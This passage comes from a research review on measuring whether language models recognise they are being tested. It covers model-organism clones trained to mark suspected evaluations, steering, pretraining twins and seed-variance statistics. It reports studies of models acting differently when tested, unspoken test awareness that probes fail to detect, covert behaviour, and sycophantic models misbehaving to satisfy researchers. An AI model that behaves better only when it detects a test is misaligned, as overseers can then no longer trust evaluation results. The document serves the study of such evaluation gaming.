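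Donnelly and colleagues built a successor that has to infer from the prompt whether it is in a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional series of models, called X100, that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep writing the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. Finally, they used a system prompt to tell it that it was an X100 model.

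The next table shows how often the clone wrote the symbol on exam questions (MMLU), harmful requests (HarmBench) and real conversations (WildChat). The last two rows show the effect of adding a direction to the clone's activations instead of a sentence to its prompt.

| Condition | Exam questions | Harmful requests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| X100 prompt only | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
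| Told "evaluation" | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Told "deployment" | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Told "not an evaluation" | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Steered towards evaluation | 99.9% | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The original Qwen model wrote the symbol less than 1 per cent of the time on every set of prompts, so the training produced the behaviour. But the original also recognises tests. In 34.5 per cent of cases, its answers to MMLU prompts included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question. The two siblings therefore differ mainly in what they do after recognising a test, and comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of test awareness.

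The clone may also have learned in part to respond to a prompt's format. Its later training used benchmark answers that contained the symbol and conversations that didn't. On one set of reasoning problems, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. On tool-use tests, which its training hadn't covered, the clone seldom wrote the symbol even when told it was being evaluated. The strongest evidence that it didn't respond only to format is that the words "not an evaluation" removed the symbol from its answers to exam questions whose format hadn't changed.

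Training also made the clone's answers much shorter than the original's and slightly lowered its scores on ability tests. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues recommend comparing a clone with its original to check whether it has the intended behaviour, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its writing and activations still look natural. They found that earlier work usually reported only the first of these checks in full. For this kind of clone, a placebo clone could learn, from documents of the same length, that X100 models write § for some reason unrelated to tests.

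Training on synthetic documents also doesn't reliably make a model believe what they describe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cites experiments in which it sometimes failed to, especially when the belief was implausible. A clone could learn facts about X100 models without applying them to itself. Without the X100 prompt, Donnelly and colleagues' clone never wrote the symbol in response to HarmBench requests.

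A closer test of natural behaviour would give a clone more knowledge about tests without telling it how to act in them. Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues found in 2026 that models that know how evaluations are designed may score as safer, even if they never mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite this result as evidence that awareness can matter even when a model doesn't express it. But a model can also learn from a text about safety tests which answers count as safe. A clone might apply that lesson everywhere, so its behaviour would improve in real use too. To distinguish this general improvement from an effect of test awareness, researchers would have to measure the clone and a placebo clone both on tests and in realistic work that neither model recognised as a test.

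Changing another trait can also change a model's awareness of being tested. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they want to hear, and found that the clones became more sensitive to signs of a test. They suggest that some models misbehave in tests to give AI safety researchers the dramatic results they seem to expect. If so, a model that recognised fewer tests might behave better when tested, so researchers can't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

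### Twins that differ from the start of pretraining

Fine-tuning can't remove what a model learned about AI evaluations in pretraining. Researchers can avoid this problem with pretraining twins, which are two models trained from scratch, one with text about AI and one without. Cameron Tice and colleagues used such twins in 2026 to study how text about AI affects alignment.

A twin trained without text about AI differs from its sibling in much more than its ability to recognise a test. Such text also describes what AI systems are, how they behave and how people expect them to behave. A model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might imitate them, whether or not it knows that it is being tested. Removing the text also removes ordinary knowledge about computing, and the twin learns something else from whatever replaces it.

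In a narrower design, researchers would remove only documents about how people test AI models and keep other text about AI. Random assignment, as in the Hubble experiments on memorisation, would then help separate the effect of those documents from chance differences. The removal would have to be thorough, since a model could learn about testing from paraphrases or work it out from general knowledge of exams and experiments. Post-training could also restore the missing knowledge, so researchers would need to confirm that the twins still differed in how well they recognised tests.

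### Changing awareness inside one model

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, as in the concept-injection experiments on introspection. The weights and the prompt stay the same, so steering keeps more constant than comparing any siblings can. Researchers can also run the same test question with and without steering, which gives each question its own control.

Anthropic has tried this on a current family of models. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview's activations and studied what happened when it suppressed the corresponding representations.

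The drawback of steering is that it puts the network into states it might never reach by itself. Donnelly and colleagues chose settings that preserved performance, and at each of six layers they added a direction only 10 or 12 per cent as large as the typical activation. Heidari and colleagues tried additions up to the average size of the activations at one layer, and Qwen3 32B gave empty answers at some settings. If a heavily steered model behaves worse on a safety test, the cause may be general damage rather than the loss of awareness of being tested. Adding a random direction of the same size can serve as a placebo.

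The direction may also represent something other than the model's own recognition of a test. Donnelly and colleagues found that one direction did not predict when the clone would write its symbol in real conversations (AUC 0.477), yet steering with it could raise the rate there from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent or lower it to 0.9 per cent. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues found that steering Qwen3 8B towards evaluation raised its average score for signs of awareness in its remarks by about 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 3, although the direction hardly predicted which prompts would produce such signs. Adding a direction may work much like adding the sentence "this is a test", without acting on whatever the model normally uses to recognise one.

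Steering can also leave some awareness in place. The clone still wrote its symbol on 90.6 per cent of exam questions when steered towards deployment, whereas the words "not an evaluation" almost eliminated the symbol. If a steered model's behaviour doesn't change, researchers therefore have to check whether it still recognises the test. That is hard without a symbol to count, because none of the probes and other methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably detect the clone's unspoken recognition.

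Editing a model's written reasoning is a gentler intervention. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes removing a model's remarks about being evaluated and letting it continue, which increased covert behaviour. Inserting such remarks from another transcript reduced it. The effects were statistically clear but partial, perhaps because the model was still somewhat aware of the evaluation after the visible remarks were removed. The effects may also depend on the model, since Amelie Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that they were at most small for the answers of open models.

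Researchers could combine steering with sibling comparisons to address the dispute over Mythos 5. They could run both the newer models and Mythos 5 on the simulated copies of the July test, with and without steering towards real use. If only the newer models became much more aggressive when steered, and steering in random directions had no such effect, awareness of being tested would explain at least part of their better behaviour. If they stayed well behaved even though they no longer recognised the test, better training would be the more likely explanation.

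## How many siblings are needed, and what do they cost?

Two models trained by the same recipe rarely get the same score, so one sibling isn't enough to tell whether a difference comes from the property under test or from the random seed. Researchers can conclude little from a gap between siblings until they know the noise floor, which is the spread of results among runs that differ only in seed.

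Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured the variation between seeds late in their project. They had fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training data because the accuracy scores barely changed. They then trained one version of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

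Error bars usually cover only the choice of test questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put that uncertainty at ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions and found the variation between training runs to be about twice as large.

Each measure has its own noise floor. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that left out the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

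### Noise in alignment measures

Some alignment measures vary far more between seeds than accuracy does. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The runs solved 34 to 49 per cent of the puzzles. When they failed, they admitted it 26 to 90 per cent of the time. Someone who compared one run from each end of that range could have attributed the seed's effect to almost any property being studied.

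Even runs with the same seed can give different results. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which slightly alters the rounding. Across six such set-ups, the admission rate ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. Repeating one set-up exactly gave an identical model all five times. In another test, they restarted training ten times from the same state, saved halfway through, and the final admission rates ranged from 11 to 88 per cent, the widest spread in eight such tests.

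This is probably because the reward left the model free to admit its failures or not. Feng and colleagues tested this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined when to use the phrase, its final frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. Training for correct answers also doesn't determine how a model describes itself or whether it remarks on being tested, so those behaviours may be noisy too. However, smaller checks with Gemma and Phi models didn't find such a large spread.

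Ordinary fine-tuning produces smaller but still substantial variation. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning gave a Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Every fine-tuned model was still more harmful than its original, so the effect of fine-tuning was large enough to detect despite the variation between seeds.

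### The number of runs per group

To compare models that have a property with siblings that lack it, researchers need several runs of each. The usual formula for the number in each group is

k = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²s² / D²

where s is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe and D is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size D. With s at 3 points and D at 5, k is 2 × 7.84 × 9 / 25, or about 6 runs per group. The formula treats s as known, and allowing for the fact that researchers estimate it from a few runs raises the number to 7. With one run per group, two siblings with no real difference between them would still come out at least 5 points apart about 24 per cent of the time.

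The number of siblings needed grows with the square of the standard deviation across runs. In Feng and colleagues' 20 runs, the admission rate had a standard deviation of 18.9 points, so detecting a difference of 20 points would take about 14 runs per group, and detecting 5 points would take about 224. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a standard deviation of 4.4 and needed about 11 runs per group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting their largest effect, which was more runs than they could afford.

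Three runs are also too few to estimate the noise precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviation, which they estimate at 4.4, could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Across that range, detecting a 5-point difference would take from 4 to about 480 runs per group.

Very small groups can make a significant result impossible. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares models that learned to cheat for reward, using a permutation test, which checks how often a random regrouping of the runs would give a difference at least as large as the one observed. With four or five runs per group, the smallest possible p-value was 0.008. With three per group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the difference.

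Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which each run with a change has a partner that started from the same pretrained model. If the partners' scores correlate at r, the s² in the formula becomes s²(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. But a shared starting point doesn't guarantee a high correlation, as Feng and colleagues' restarted runs show.

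A claim about one existing model needs a different calculation, because nobody can average over other versions of that model. Suppose the scores of siblings without the property have a standard deviation of 3 points. With five siblings, the model's score has to differ from their average by about 9 points before seed variation becomes an unlikely explanation. Even with unlimited siblings, the threshold would be 5.9 points, because the model's own score depends partly on its seed. Adding seed variants therefore can't distinguish a 5-point gap in a single model from luck. A sibling trained with the same seed and data order could help, if training is stable enough for the two models to stay close.

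### Why more test questions don't replace more runs

A longer test measures one model more precisely, but it doesn't show how another training run would have scored. Suppose training noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and each model answers 1,000 questions, getting about 75 per cent right. The choice of questions adds 1.4 points of uncertainty, for a combined 3.3. Using 10,000 questions lowers the total only to 3.0. Training a second model and giving it another 1,000 questions lowers the uncertainty of the average to 2.3.

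*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a precise measurement of one run can mislead. It compares how faithful a model's reasoning is under two training objectives, with three seeds for each. Under one objective, the three runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant by that run's own controls, but the direction of the effect depended on the seed.

Researchers still often rely on single training runs because training takes so much more computing power than testing. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives this reason for using one model for most of its results. *SHARD* (2026), which trains models to be safe without refusing too much, did not retrain every model with several seeds because computing power was limited. Instead, it sampled five answers per prompt from each of two trained models, and it acknowledges that this doesn't substitute for retraining.

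Extra items help when researchers randomly assign each one to a sibling, as in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' memorisation method, because chance differences on individual items average out. But the estimate still comes from only two training runs.

### What each kind of sibling costs

A common estimate of the computation needed for training, which Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use in *DataDecide*, is

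operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Converting operations into money requires a chip's speed and price. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens in about a day and a half on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, which is roughly 10¹⁸ operations per chip per hour. An H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last column gives the cost of two groups of seven.

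| Sibling | Operations | H100-hours | One | Fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed variant: 160 million weights, 300 billion tokens | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 290 | $850 | $12,000 |
| Seed variant: 7 billion weights, 4 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²³ | 170,000 | $500,000 | $7 million |
| Mid-training variant: 7 billion weights, 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $6,200 | $87,000 |
| Fine-tuned clone: 7 billion weights, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4 | $1.20 | $17 |
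| Saved checkpoint | None | None | Storage only | Storage only |

Checkpoints take the least compute of any sibling, but those from a single run share a seed, so comparing them can't measure the noise floor. Repeating only mid-training takes about an eightieth of the compute needed to repeat the whole 7-billion-weight run, but it measures only the noise that arises in that last stage.

These figures are rough, because small models often use chips less efficiently and many customers pay more for chips than the figures assume. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports a price of $3.99 per H100-hour in October 2026, or about $4,765 for the whole pretraining run. The clone's price leaves out making the training data and running the tests, which can easily cost more than the training. Clones trained with reinforcement learning or on long reasoning also cost more.

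Seed variants quickly become unaffordable for larger models. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished version. At the November price, that would cost about $4.1 million, or $57 million for fourteen such runs.

### Public families of siblings

Researchers can avoid much of this expense by using models that others have released.

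| Suite | Sizes (weights) | Runs | What the seed varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size | Starting weights and data order |
| DataDecide | 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 training collections | Starting weights and data order |
| OLMo 2 | 7 and 13 billion | 3 and 4 | Data order in mid-training only |
| MultiBERTs | About 110 million | 25 | Starting weights and data order |

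The MultiBERTs are now mainly of historical interest. They are copies of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words and can't answer questions about itself. Each run took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's chips. Sellam and colleagues also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which is still useful. It repeatedly draws random samples of both the runs and the test questions, so its error bars include variation from both sources.

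PolyPythias offers the most seeds of any current suite in the table, and it also includes a set of 160-million-weight runs that differ only in data order. Two of its ten largest models are outliers, so an evaluator risks choosing one of them. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify both from statistics of their weights, but reliable prediction took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping a bad run at that point would save little computation. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained only one of their Greek-reasoning runs, it could equally have been the one that scored 68.7. Occasional failures like these also make the formula less reliable, since it assumes that scores vary fairly evenly around their average.

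DataDecide has 1,050 models but only three seeds for each recipe. At every size below 1 billion weights, the second and third runs stop after 25 per cent of the target computation, so only the largest models have three finished runs to compare. Magnusson and colleagues found a standard deviation of up to 2 points between those runs. With that much noise, the smallest difference that three runs per group can reliably detect is about 4.6 points, or somewhat more after the small-sample correction.

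OLMo 2's models are large enough to answer questions about themselves, but its variants share nearly all of their training. The labels also need checking, because *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the final 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model didn't match the last checkpoint of the mid-training run it supposedly came from. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files before an experiment would catch this mismatch and the mislabelled Pythia runs that Tang and colleagues found.

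More independent siblings of this size exist. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with the Llama 2 design and 7 billion weights, each with a different seed and on 210 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues reported in 2025 that the intermediate checkpoints were not public.

### Do results from small models carry over?

Small models predict some properties of larger ones well. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how the Pythia models' internal representations of grammar and meaning developed during training, and these patterns correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 across model sizes. Magnusson and colleagues ranked training datasets by how well 150-million-parameter models trained on them performed. For about 80 per cent of dataset pairs, the ranking correctly predicted which one would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Results on some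 tests were much easier to predict than on others.

Findings about self-knowledge probably carry over less well from small models to large ones. Only the largest models in the experiment with invented shoppers could report their preferences accurately, and models with about 2 billion weights showed no lower uncertainty on their own text than on other text. A null result from PolyPythias, whose largest models have 410 million weights, would therefore be weak evidence about a current model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out Pythia models with fewer than 410 million weights because they performed too poorly even on its tests of basic skills.

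A noise floor measured on one model doesn't reliably apply to another either. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the admission rate still varied widely at 7 and 32 billion weights, but the share of puzzles solved varied more than it had in the smallest models. In the same experiments, penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 points in the small Qwen model and from 28 to 9 points in a 7-billion-weight one. With the penalty, the small model solved fewer puzzles and the larger one solved slightly more. Public suites can give a first estimate of the noise, but the final estimate has to come from models close to the one under test.

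### Who can run these controls on frontier models?

The developer of a frontier model has its checkpoints and can clone it. Outsiders usually have only the released versions, so they compare one dated release with the next. Those releases can differ in training data, post-training or even size, and the developer may not publish the changes. In Banaei and colleagues' study, a checkpoint from before mid-training was a poor control even though they knew exactly how it differed, and a control with unknown differences is even harder to interpret.

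Outsiders can sometimes make clones of closed models, as several of the studies of self-reports and emergent misalignment did with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But the researchers could not inspect the weights, and these models are well behind the current frontier.

Of the developers covered here, the Allen Institute for AI publicly shares the most complete set of siblings. Banaei and colleagues could build a near-exact twin because the institute had released the weights, the optimiser's state (the running record that training uses to set the size of each step), the settings and the order of the data. They then put both twins through the same post-training.

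Some testers also get early access to closed models. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. That version could serve as a checkpoint sibling of the released model if the institute tested both and knew what training came between them. Developers could also give testers ordinary chat access to a saved checkpoint or a placebo clone at modest cost, since most of the behavioural comparisons don't require access to the weights.

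Seed variants of a frontier model are harder to provide, because the developer may have trained the model only once. Restarting reinforcement learning from a saved state would be much cheaper than repeating pretraining. Feng and colleagues' experiments suggest that even siblings that diverge only during reinforcement learning can differ widely in what their responses disclose to users.
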